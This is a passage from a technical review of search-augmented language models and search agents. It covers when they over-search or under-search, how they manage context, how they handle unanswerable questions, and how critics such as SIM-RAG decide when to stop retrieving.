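A system has to choose what to keep before it knows what later searches will find. Suppose it is asked where the director of the 2019 film *Parasite* was born, and it shortens the first article to "Bong Joon Ho directed *Parasite*", leaving out the release year because the question already gives it. If the next search returns a page about Charles Band's *Parasite* that doesn't give a release year, the system can no longer tell from its context which director made the 2019 film, because it discarded the year that would have shown this.

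*LongSeeker* (2026) describes a search agent that manages its own context and tends to keep more text early on, probably because it cannot yet tell what is irrelevant.

The system in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) extracts the relevant sentences from each long Wikipedia article before the agent takes its next step. The sentences keep their original wording, as in S2G-RAG, so a user can still check them against the source.

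In *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026), a search agent worked until its context reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. It then wrote a summary and continued with a new context that contained the task, the summary and the most recent step. The next summary also condensed the previous one, so a detail left out of one summary could return only through another search.

Rewarding only final answers makes it hard to train a model to write good summaries, because an omission may cause trouble only many steps later. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave a summary a higher reward the more closely the model's next-word probabilities with the summary matched those with the full history. They also trained the model to act after a summary as it would have with the full history.

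On 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require long searches through a fixed collection of documents, this method scored 4.6 percentage points higher than training on final answers alone. It also used fewer searches and other tool calls. But the method treats the full history as the standard to copy. If distractors in that history misled the model, a faithful summary might preserve the mistake, and only the reward for correct answers would discourage this.

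In *Retrieval Feedback Memory Enhancement Large Model Retrieval Generation Method* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 extracts facts about the people and things in the query from the new passages in each round. The system adds these facts to an evidence pool, and a small classifier predicts whether the pool is complete. If the pool is incomplete, the system searches for what is missing.

One question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The first round added the director's name, Xawery Żuławski, to the pool. The second search used that name and found his mother, Małgorzata Braunek. But suppose the first search had also returned a page about Żuławski's family that did not mention the film. The extraction step would probably have discarded that page, because nothing yet connected him to the question.

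With Mistral 7B as the answering model, this system scored 32.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 21.6% for a single search. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pool, because the system also wrote better queries and used GPT-3.5, a stronger model than Mistral.

*ClueFlow* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more structured pool. Its agent keeps separate records of evidence and possible answers. Each possible answer has a list of the conditions it meets and those still to check. The agent can also mark an answer as rejected while keeping it on record, which should help the agent avoid investigating it again.

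### Compression in long-running search agents

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of managing context. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3.5-397B on 100 BrowseComp questions, which require long searches of the live web. "Gave up" includes wrong answers in which the agent expressed uncertainty, and "ran out" means the agent reached a limit before answering.

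| What the agent kept | Correct | Gave up | Ran out | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 21.7 |
| A summary, written at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Only the last result, after each reset | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 40.8 |
| The last three rounds | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| The last three rounds and a summary | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 46.8 |
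| Reports from helper agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

Every method improved accuracy, but each also made the agent's tool calls about double or more. With summaries, the agent almost never gave up, but many of those runs ended at the limit of 100 steps instead of with a correct answer. Xia and colleagues therefore see context management mainly as a way to make an agent search more. Their results don't show whether an agent would reason better from a shorter context after the same number of searches.

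The best method also depended on the model. Helper agents, which each handle part of the search and return only a short report, gave Qwen3.5 its highest average over three benchmarks. For GLM-4.7, they were the worst of the seven methods, but still better than keeping everything.

Even deleting nearly all of the context can help. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes an agent that clears its search history when the context gets too long, then restarts from the original question and a brief task description. This raised its BrowseComp score from 47.0% to 57.6%. Restarting may free the agent from a poor early plan, which could outweigh the loss of evidence.

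The gains are smaller on harder searches. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), clearing the history and checking each answer before submitting it raised accuracy by 14 points on BrowseComp but by 6.8 points on a harder benchmark, where the final score was 16.8%.

### Stopping early and cleaning the context

Stopping early keeps later distractors out of the context, while cleaning removes irrelevant text that is already there. In the *Parasite* example, stopping after the second search would prevent the system from finding the page about the 1982 film, but it would leave irrelevant text from the first two searches in the context. Cleaning could remove that text, but it couldn't supply Bong's birthplace if the system had stopped after one search.

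Two experiments changed the stopping decision without changing how the system cleaned its context. When agents gave up or offered an uncertain wrong answer, Xia and colleagues told them to continue, up to twice, with their full search history intact. On BrowseComp, the share of runs ending in these failures hardly changed, from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7. Cleaning the context reduced these failures much more, so the accumulated text seems to have been a large part of the problem.

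With the evidence pool in place, Li and colleagues compared letting their classifier decide when to stop searching against always searching three times. They used 500 questions from each of two datasets.

| Answering model and questions | Average searches with the classifier | Score with the classifier | Score with three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Natural Questions | 1.93 | 30.6% | 29.5% |
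| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 2.34 | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| Gemma 2B, StrategyQA | 2.31 | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 2.62 | 72.6% | 70.2% |

The classifier saved between 13% and 36% of the searches. Scores rose slightly in three cases and fell in one, but chance could easily explain differences of this size in a single run of 500 questions. One possible reason the answers did not clearly improve is that the pool had already filtered out much of the text that an extra search would have added.

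## How searching continues past the useful point

Over-retrieval can lead to more over-retrieval, because a distractor in one round's results can change what the system searches for next. For example, after finding the page about the 1982 film *Parasite*, a model might search for the birthplace of its director, Charles Band, and then for his other films. The new pages would be consistent with each other, but none would mention Bong Joon Ho, who directed the 2019 film of the same name.

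*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) examines how early results steer a search, using invented worlds made of short documents. The order of the first evidence seemed to affect final answers more when agents had to search than when they received all the evidence at once. Work on a dead end also kept agents on unproductive paths, and context length didn't fully explain this. But the agents that searched also had limited tool calls and could miss evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early results on later queries.

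### The same passages keep coming back

*ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,482 runs of the search agent Tongyi DeepResearch. Each search returned ten documents. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new in the second search and 6.6 in the third, but only 3.9 from the eighth search onward. More than half of the documents the agent opened appeared again in later results, usually in the top three.

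This happened partly because the agent kept sending similar queries. Consecutive queries had an average similarity of 0.66, where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.24 for queries from different runs. The search engine also had no record of what the agent had already read, so it kept ranking the same good matches first.

Zhao and colleagues describe an extreme case from BRIGHT-PRO, in which an agent was asked whether members of different biological families can reproduce sexually with each other. The agent searched for twelve rounds and retrieved five passages each time, but the 60 results contained only 28 distinct documents. A passage about the closest relatives of primates appeared seven times, and one about human monogamy appeared five times. The agent reworded its queries a great deal, at one point asking about baboon hybrids, but many of the same passages came back.

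The agent found three of the seven supporting documents, including one about a cross between a daylily and a plant from another family. It never found the main evidence about what normally prevents such crosses, and its answer scored 3 out of 5. The run was wasteful, but most of it was not redundant search as Tang and colleagues define it, because the agent still lacked evidence. Stopping earlier would have saved time but would not have improved the answer, which required different search results.

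A search tool can provide unseen documents by filtering out repeats. Chen and colleagues built one that fills every result slot with unseen documents and lists previously returned ones separately, so that the agent can still open them. That list is important because, in the successful runs, about 27% of useful visits were to documents that an earlier search had returned but the agent had not opened at the time.

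They also trained a retriever that uses the main question, the agent's reasoning and its earlier queries, and learns to give lower ranks to documents the agent has already read. Tongyi DeepResearch answered 49.2% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with this retriever, and 45.3% with a version of the retriever that used only the current query.

### When queries drift from the question

A model can also lose track of what the user asked. In *Fishing for Answers*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested a system on 1,000 questions about more than 40,000 government documents. One user had left a company three years earlier and asked whether they could still recover their housing fund contributions. The model rewrote this as a query about time limits for withdrawing from the fund, then as one about withdrawal conditions for employees who had resigned. The results covered ordinary withdrawals,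 not the recovery of contributions from a former employer.

Lin and colleagues call this *query drift*. They divided their questions into four levels, and only levels 3 and 4 required reasoning to find the evidence. Another model graded the answers out of 100.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 89.5 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| Several searches | 86.5 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
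| Several, plus a search with the original question | 90.0 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| The same, plus deletion of unhelpful passages | 91.5 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 |

Searching several times helped with the harder questions but slightly hurt performance on the easier ones. Lin and colleagues attribute the losses to query drift, though they don't report how often queries drifted. If each difficulty level had about the same number of questions, a three-point loss is only seven or eight questions, so chance may also explain some of the drop.

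Their remedy is to search with both the user's original question and the model's rewritten query in the first round. This raised the scores on both easier levels by 3.5 points. Some of that gain may come from having more passages to read in the first round rather than from preventing drift.

Changing a query substantially is often the right choice. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports that the strongest systems changed their queries most between searches. On a measure where 0 means no change, the median was 0.38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.10 for the much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) describes agents that alternated between making large changes and resubmitting earlier queries. Repetition appeared from the third round onward, probably as the agents began to stall. Limiting only how far queries can change might therefore prevent some drift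 but encourage repetition.

### Recognising useless results without stopping

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found that failure to recognize useless results is not the main reason models keep searching. They gave agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that, in some conditions, returned only paragraphs belonging to other questions. When asked about each result separately, the models called 97–100% of these paragraphs useless.

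They rarely acted on that judgment. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they usually kept searching until they had used all eight permitted actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the software forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

The original prompt did not mention the limit or tell the agents that leaving a question unanswered counted as a failure, so they had some reason to continue. When Zhang and colleagues added this information, the three smallest models usually waited until their last action to answer. Doubling the limit roughly doubled their searches with the broken tool but did not improve their success. When the prompt instead told the models to answer after five useless results, two of them answered early regardless of what they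 had judged, and the others followed the rule only partly.

Software that enforced this rule worked better, raising Haiku 4.5's average success from 50.1% to 59.8% across six conditions, including some where tools worked normally or recovered after a few failures. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence without prompting, and its average gain of two points could be chance. Unrelated paragraphs are also unusually easy to recognise. When failed results were on the question's topic, the models called 76–97% of them useless, but answered after five such judgments on at most 23% of questions.

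A cluttered context can instead make an agent stop too soon. Lin and colleagues gave their agent part of the evidence it needed, padded with irrelevant passages. As the context grew from 3,000 to 12,000 tokens, the chance that the agent would search again fell from 95% to 25%. They call this *retrieval laziness*. One possible explanation for the difference is that the real evidence made the agent's context look complete. Reasoning may also matter, since Lin and colleagues' agent reasoned before each search. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B answered 11% of broken-tool questions from memory with its reasoning mode off and 97% with it on.

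An agent can also keep searching after it has found the answer. In another BRIGHT-PRO run, a user wanted the name of a psychological effect. By the second round, the agent had found passages about the frequency illusion, also known as the Baader–Meinhof phenomenon, which answered the question. It then searched for four more rounds, covering the spotlight effect, the illusion of control, Jungian synchronicity and the clustering illusion. The final answer was correct and scored 4 out of 5, but it was a survey of related ideas.

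### How many searches are avoidable?

*Search Wisely* defines the two failures for each step of a run. Let M be what the model knows from training, and let s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ be the steps before step t, including any retrieved text.

- **Over-search** occurs at step t if the model searches but could have worked out that step's answer from M and s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ alone.
- **Under-search** occurs at step t if the model does not search and its answer for that step is wrong.

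Over-search covers both unnecessary and redundant searches, since the answer may come from the model's memory or from earlier passages. To measure it, the researchers stopped each run just before a search and told the model to answer from its own knowledge. A second model then checked whether this answer matched the one the first model had given after searching.

On four sets of multi-hop questions, 20.2% of R1-Searcher's searches and 27.7% of Search-R1's left the answer unchanged, so Search-R1 could have skipped more than a quarter of its searches. However, the check did not test whether answers were correct, so these figures include searches that left a wrong answer unchanged. They also include searches that confirmed a fact the model remembered, although a user might want the source.

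To measure under-search, the researchers checked the steps without a search against answers from ChatGPT-4o. R1-Searcher was wrong in 63% of these steps and Search-R1 in 34%. These figures probably overstate how often a search would have helped, because a model can also misread evidence or draw the wrong conclusion from it. He et al. found that such mistakes caused about half of a similar model's wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

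In *Over-Searching in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (the published version of *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured unnecessary searches on questions that six models had handled correctly. They removed searches from the end of each run to find the smallest number that still gave a correct response. The models averaged 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough, which is 70.5% more than necessary but only about one extra search for every four questions. The calculation leaves out wrong answers, which may well have involved longer searches.

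Training can make the problem much worse. Tang and colleagues found that when a model was rewarded only for its final answers, redundant searches eventually made up about half of the total.

Wasted searching is easier to see in long research tasks. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tracked when six agents found the evidence for 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The agents usually found it early or not at all. When they answered wrongly, they had often kept searching long after they stopped finding anything new. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33.

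Hard questions may explain both the long searches and the wrong answers. Liu, Mao and colleagues estimate that stopping after 20 searches would preserve 86–92% of each agent's correct answers. This estimate assumes that an agent would give the same answer if it stopped early. Even then, the limit would lose roughly one correct answer in ten.

### Questions that no search can answer

A search system can fail to distinguish a question with no answer from one that needs more searching, because in both cases the results don't answer the question. To study this, Xie and colleagues created OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions, half answerable and half not. They paired the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, so that a model couldn't easily tell them apart by style.

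Nine models answered the questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question. On answerable questions, searching raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8%, a gain of 13.3 percentage points. On unanswerable questions, it lowered the rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%, a loss of 7.0 points. The paper reports these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative figures.

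The table shows how often the models abstained on each kind of unanswerable question.

| Why there is no answer | Example | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| The question assumes something false | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| The question is ambiguous | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% | 22.0% |

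A search can make a model's answer worse. Without searching, Kimi K2 answered a question about the location of Atlantis by explaining that Atlantis has no accepted location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than 60% of the average loss. Its abstention rate fell from 60.8% without search to 27.5% with it. Searching had a modest effect on most of the other eight models, whose rates fell by an average of 2.5 points, and one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly. The nine models' scores without search average 53.6%, not the reported 54.7%, which makes the overall loss about six points.

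Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven. Its abstention rate fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with a limit of 19. Its average score across answerable and unanswerable questions peaked at 60.85% with a limit of three and was 60.05% with a limit of 19, a difference of about ten questions.

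### What the retrieved passages suggest

Six models were much more likely to abstain when their search results indicated that the question had no answer. They abstained on only 16–20% of unanswerable questions when none of the passages indicated this, and on 89–99% when all of them did. Such passages made up only 13–22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions, which is unsurprising because people usually write about what they know.

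These figures do not show that the passages caused the difference, because Xie and colleagues grouped the questions by what the searches returned. A famous unsolved problem, for example, may be both easier to recognise as unanswerable and more likely to have a page explaining why. They describe the remaining passages as supporting an answer, but their classification prompt covered only whether a passage gave a reason to abstain, so some of these may have been irrelevant.

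Source quality affected cost more than accuracy. When Xie and colleagues replaced current Wikipedia with C5, a noisy collection of web text, average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1% and abstention hardly changed, but the cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high. They attribute this to extra searches, although longer passages would also raise the cost. *DeepStress* (2026) lends some support to their explanation. Its GPT-based agents generally searched more as the documents got worse, especially when set to reason for longer, while most specialised open models changed little.

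Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini in conversations of up to nine turns. After a series of answerable questions, it became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable one. After a series of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate stayed about the same or rose slightly. Each turn was a separate question from a user, so this test doesn't show what happens over several rounds of searching for one answer.

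### Tokens Per Correctness

Xie and colleagues measure efficiency with *Tokens Per Correctness* (TPC), the average cost of each correct response:

TPC = total cost of all questions / number of correct responses.

The cost of one question is

g + 0.25x + 500s,

where g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number of tokens in its input, and s is the number of searches. Correctly abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as a correct response.

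Suppose a system makes one search, generates 300 tokens and takes 2,000 input tokens. The total is 300 + 500 + 500 = 1,300 units. With three searches, 700 generated tokens and 6,000 input tokens, the total is 700 + 1,500 + 1,500 = 3,700 units. If 70% of responses are correct in both cases, TPC is 1,300/0.7 = 1,857 with one search and 3,700/0.7 = 5,286 with three.

TPC can also rise when the extra searches are useful. If the two additional searches raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, TPC would rise from 1,857 to 4,625. The extra 2,400 units per question would produce one more correct response for every ten questions, so each additional correct response would take 24,000 units. A rising TPC therefore shows that correct responses take more units on average, but not whether the additional ones are worth the extra units.

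Xie and colleagues base TPC's weights on prices of $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, but TPC counts it as 500. TPC therefore gives too little weight to paid web searches, although 500 may be reasonable for searching a private collection.

Average TPC across the nine models doubled from 382 without search to 765 with it. For o4-mini, it rose from 722 with no searches to more than 9,000 with a limit of 19 searches. A version of o4-mini built for long research tasks reached about 38,900. It also had the highest accuracy on answerable questions in its comparison, so its high TPC does not mean that all the extra work was wasted.

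### Prompts and documents that encourage abstention

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies that required no training. One prompt told the model that a question might be unanswerable, and another added five worked examples. A third method had the model decide whether the question was answerable before trying to answer it. The fourth kept the original prompt but added ten artificial documents per question to the search collection, each explaining why the relevant information was unavailable. The table shows averages for six models.

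| Remedy | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Checking answerability first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Artificial documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The worked examples improved abstention the most but also lost the most correct answers. If every mistake is equally serious, the gain outweighs the loss when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. Real users may ask fewer unanswerable questions than that, and the examples would then do more harm than good. The examples may also have helped more here than they would elsewhere, because they closely resembled the test questions. For instance, one example asked who would be president of the United States in 2050.

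Adding artificial documents saying that no information exists raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that the search tool ranked these documents too low or that other passages outnumbered them. Even if they worked better, they would be risky, since they could lead a model to abstain on a question that does have an answer.

### Do extra searches make answers worse?

On short, answerable questions, extra searches seem mainly to add cost. With a limit of 19 searches, o4-mini still answered about 74% of OverSearchQA's answerable questions correctly, compared with 62.5% when it could not search. *AutoSearch* (2026) similarly reports that a Qwen model made to run a fixed number of searches was close to its best accuracy on Natural Questions after one search. Averages can hide some harm, however, because a later search may correct one answer and spoil another.

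Extra searching may do more harm in long reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write reports with 2 to 150 tool calls. The factual accuracy of their cited claims fell by about 42% on average as the number of calls rose. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 79% to 46% between 2 and 10 calls. More than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so the problem seems to be how the models used their sources. Lee and colleagues found that agents with tools did worse than the same models without them when the input contained irrelevant text, which also suggests that extra steps can do harm.

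Longer searches help on other tasks. In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of scientific research tasks, the systems that searched more were clearly more accurate. GPT-5.1 with search averaged fewer than two searches per question and had a low success rate. However, the systems that searched most were deep research agents, and other parts of their design may explain some of their advantage. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) found that each additional tool call tended to uncover fewer new facts, but that GPT-5 tended to answer before it had enough evidence.

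Zhao and colleagues measured these diminishing returns by requiring GPT-5 mini to search exactly one, two or three times. With the best retriever, the average quality of its answers rose from 3.95 out of 5 after one round to 4.26 after two and 4.31 after three. With BM25, it rose from 3.67 to 4.05 and then 4.12.

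## Checking sufficiency with the model itself or a separate critic

A system can let the answering model decide whether to search again or give that decision to a separate model. Most methods from 2023 and 2024 relied on the answering model. Later systems used a small critic trained to make the decision, and some critics now also identify what fact is missing.

### Checks that use the answering model

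The simplest check is to ask the model whether it knows enough to answer. Other methods look for signs of uncertainty as the model writes. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) introduced FLARE, which drafts the next sentence and searches if any token in it has a low probability. DRAGIN (Su et al.) also considers how strongly later tokens depend on the uncertain one. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi et al., 2024) compares the model's internal states over 20 drafts of the same text. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu et al., 2023) trains a model to write special "reflection tokens", one of which calls for a search.

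| Method | What it reads | When it searches | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The model's reply | The model replies that it lacks the knowledge | Text output only |
| FLARE | The probability of each token in a draft sentence | Any probability is below a threshold | Token probabilities, which GPT-3.5's API supplied |
| DRAGIN | Uncertainty at each token, and attention from later tokens | The combined score is above a threshold | Token probabilities and attention weights |
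| SeaKR | Internal states at the end of 20 drafts | The states differ too much | Internal states |
| Self-RAG | A reflection token | The token is "yes", or "yes" is likely enough | The model's weights, to train it |

In the *Parasite* example, FLARE might draft "Bong Joon Ho was born in Seoul." If the threshold is 0.5 and the model gives "Seoul" a probability of 0.3, the system searches and rewrites the sentence. A query containing "Seoul" could retrieve misleading pages, so the system leaves the word out or asks a question such as "Where was Bong Joon Ho born?" But if the model gives "Seoul" a probability of 0.9, the system keeps the sentence without searching, so FLARE can't catch mistakes to which the model gives a high probability.

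A low probability may also mean only that the model could have worded the sentence differently. DRAGIN tries to exclude such cases by giving each token a score:

score = entropy × highest attention from any later token × s,

where s is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. Entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible tokens at that position, is high when the model has several likely options. If the model gives Seoul a probability of 0.5, Daegu 0.3 and Busan 0.2, the entropy is about 1.03. If a later token gives "Seoul" 0.4 of its attention, the score is about 0.41. When a score is above the threshold, the system searches for the earlier words that the model attended to most as it wrote the uncertain one.

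SeaKR avoids the wording problem by comparing the model's internal states across drafts. It takes a vector from the end of each draft and computes the determinant of the matrix of these vectors' inner products. For two vectors of length 1 with inner product c, the determinant is 1 − c². This is about 0.02 when c = 0.99 and 0.75 when c = 0.5, so a higher value means the drafts differ more. SeaKR uses this as an uncertainty score. It searches when the score is high, then chooses the retrieved passage that leaves the model least uncertain. In one example, the model drafted a wrong birthday for the film director Alejandro Jodorowsky, and the high score triggered a search. SeaKR then chose the second result, which gave his birthday, over the top one, which didn't.

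Yao and colleagues also tried asking the model directly whether it had sufficient knowledge, instead of using the score. Exact match on 500 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 31.4% to 27.0%, which was worse than the 29.0% from searching at every step with no check. The order was the same on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, but the differences were under two points. The change may also have made SeaKR worse at choosing passages. The model was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and newer models may well be better at judging their own knowledge.

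Self-RAG builds the check into the model. Asai and colleagues trained a critic on thousands of examples labelled by GPT-4. The critic added reflection tokens to a large set of training texts, and the answering model learned to write these tokens itself, so the finished system runs without a critic. The tokens indicate whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written, and how useful the answer is. However, the model processes each passage separately, so it can overlook a missing hop. The passage-by-passage scores described earlier have the same weakness.

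In Yao and colleagues' tests, Self-RAG had the best exact match on Natural Questions, 32.3%, but scored only 4.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They attribute the low score to training data modelled on simple questions. Its F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 19.6%, so some of the answers that failed exact match were probably correct but contained extra words.

### Fewer searches, but not better answers

FLARE and SeaKR check whether the model can write the next sentence from its memory and the sentences it has already written. This can prevent unnecessary searches, but it doesn't test whether the retrieved evidence is enough to answer the whole question. Much like IRCoT, SeaKR stops when the model writes "So the final answer is" or reaches the search limit.

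*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared 35 methods, all with Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 questions from each of six datasets. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table shows some of the HotpotQA results, with the average number of searches and model calls per question.

| Method | Correct | Searches | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
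| No search | 28.6% | 0 | 1.0 |
| One search | 41.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 43.8% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| FLARE | 37.2% | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| DRAGIN | 43.0% | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| SeaKR | 42.4% | 1.8 | 9.9 |

DRAGIN made about a quarter fewer searches than IRCoT, and SeaKR made about half as many. Both were slightly less accurate than IRCoT, DRAGIN by four questions and SeaKR by seven, but these differences could easily be chance. Both also called the model more often than IRCoT, so they did not necessarily use less compute. FLARE searched the most and did worse than a single search.

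Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted whether the model could answer a question without searching. Most did little better than chance. SeaKR did well on single-hop questions but worse on multi-hop ones, where the internal state it reads from the model may reveal less about the whole chain of facts. Simple uncertainty measures, limited to at most one search, were about as accurate as the more complex methods on single-hop questions and needed far less computation.

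*Retrieval-Augmented Generation by Evidence Retroactivity in LLMs* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a check that does take the retrieved evidence into account. The model answers once with step-by-step reasoning and once directly, with more randomness, and the system stops searching if the model judges that the two answers match. This would catch a model that answers "Seoul" once and "Daegu" once, but not one that answers "Seoul" both times.

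### How SIM-RAG trains a critic

SIM-RAG, which Yang and colleagues presented at the SIGIR information retrieval conference in 2025, has a separate critic that learns from the system's own successes and failures. Its training has four steps:

1. The system takes a question with a known answer and drafts an answer, with reasons, before searching.
2. It compares the draft with the known answer. It then saves the question, context, draft and reasons with the label "accept" if the answers match and "reject" if they don't.
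3. It writes a query, adds the query and results to the context, and drafts another answer. This continues for a fixed number of rounds, even after a correct draft.
4. A small Flan-T5 language model learns to predict the label from the rest of each record.

With N questions and T drafts per question, this method produces N × T labelled examples without human judgments of the evidence. It needs only questions with known answers, which most test sets already have. Because practice runs continue after a correct draft, the examples can include cases where further retrieval made a correct answer wrong.

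When the system is in use, it has no known answer to compare the draft with, so it uses the critic's prediction to choose whether to return the draft or search again. The table applies both stages to the *Parasite* trace, assuming the critic makes no mistakes.

| Searches so far | Draft answer | Label during practice | What happens in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seoul | reject | The system searches for the director |
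| 1 | Seoul | reject | The system searches for his birthplace |
| 2 | Daegu | accept | The system returns "Daegu" |
| 3 | Los Angeles | reject | The system never reaches this round |

The critic can learn to reject a birthplace for Bong that nothing in the context supports, and to accept one that appears in a biography of the right person, without having memorized where Bong was born. Checking an answer this way seems to be easier than producing one. Even after training on HotpotQA, a Flan-T5 model with 783 million parameters answered only 14.7% of its questions correctly, but the same model could act as a useful critic for GPT-4.

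If the critic wrongly rejects "Daegu", it causes the over-retrieval it is meant to prevent, and the next search may lead the system to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues give an example of a question that their system got wrong after zero and one searches, right after two, and wrong again after three. They don't report how often a third search had this effect. In their test on 500 HotpotQA questions, accuracy improved as they raised the limit from zero to six rounds, so any such losses were smaller than the gains from further searches.

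### What SIM-RAG achieved

The table shows exact match in percent. The lite critic has 783 million parameters and the full one has 2.85 billion.

| System | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no search | 59.6 | 27.5 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4, one search (standard RAG) | 60.3 | 35.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4 with the lite critic | 77.3 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4 with the full critic | 77.5 | 39.8 | 46.1 |
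| Llama 3 8B, no search | 55.7 | 20.0 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3 8B with the full critic | 70.7 | 32.7 | 34.1 |

With GPT-4, the full critic beat standard RAG by 17.2 points on TriviaQA (16.0 according to the paper's text), 4.1 on HotpotQA and 17.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The large gain on TriviaQA is surprising because most of its questions need only one short piece of evidence. One possible reason is that each round gives the model another attempt as well as more text, and a critic trained to recognise correct answers can benefit from extra attempts even when the new text adds little. Yang and colleagues didn't run the same loop with a fixed number of searches, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from better stopping.

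SIM-RAG's comparison with other multi-round methods is uneven because the scores for SeaKR and DRAGIN come from Llama 2, a weaker model than either of those used for SIM-RAG. The table also lists SeaKR's TriviaQA score as 42.6%, but Yao and colleagues report that score for step-by-step reasoning without retrieval and 54.4% for SeaKR.

With Llama 3 8B, SeaKR scored 36.0% on HotpotQA and 40.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, higher than SIM-RAG with a Llama 3 model of the same size. Yao and colleagues used samples of 500 questions, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but they give no reason to think SIM-RAG is better when both use a similar model. Auto-RAG, which fine-tunes the whole answering model, also scored higher than SIM-RAG with Llama 3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 38.8%.

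The version of FLARE in the comparison scored 55.8%, 19.7% and 25.8% on the three datasets, almost the same as Llama 3 without search. This suggests that FLARE rarely searched or gained nothing when it did, and a reproduction this weak makes any new method look better by comparison.

### How much a better critic could add

Yang and colleagues measured the most that better stopping could achieve by replacing the lite critic with a perfect one, which accepted a draft if and only if it matched the reference answer. On 500 HotpotQA questions with up to six searches, the perfect critic raised exact match to 47.2%. The lite critic reached about 30.1%, compared with 20.0% without searching. (The baseline indicates that the answering model was Llama 3.)

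A better critic could therefore have added up to 17 points. For the other 52.8% of questions, no draft matched the reference answer, so no stopping policy could have helped without better queries, passages or reasoning. The 47.2% ceiling is generous because a perfect critic also accepts a lucky guess from any round.

The real critic wrongly accepts some answers and wrongly rejects others. With no searches allowed, SIM-RAG scored lower than the answering model alone because the critic rejected some correct answers and the system abstained. With GPT-4 on HotpotQA, the reported figures are 63.9% for correct rejections and 13.6% for correct acceptances. If these are shares of all decisions, as seems likely, the critic was right 77.5% of the time. A critic that rejected every draft would have been right at least 63.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the critic recognises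 when to stop.

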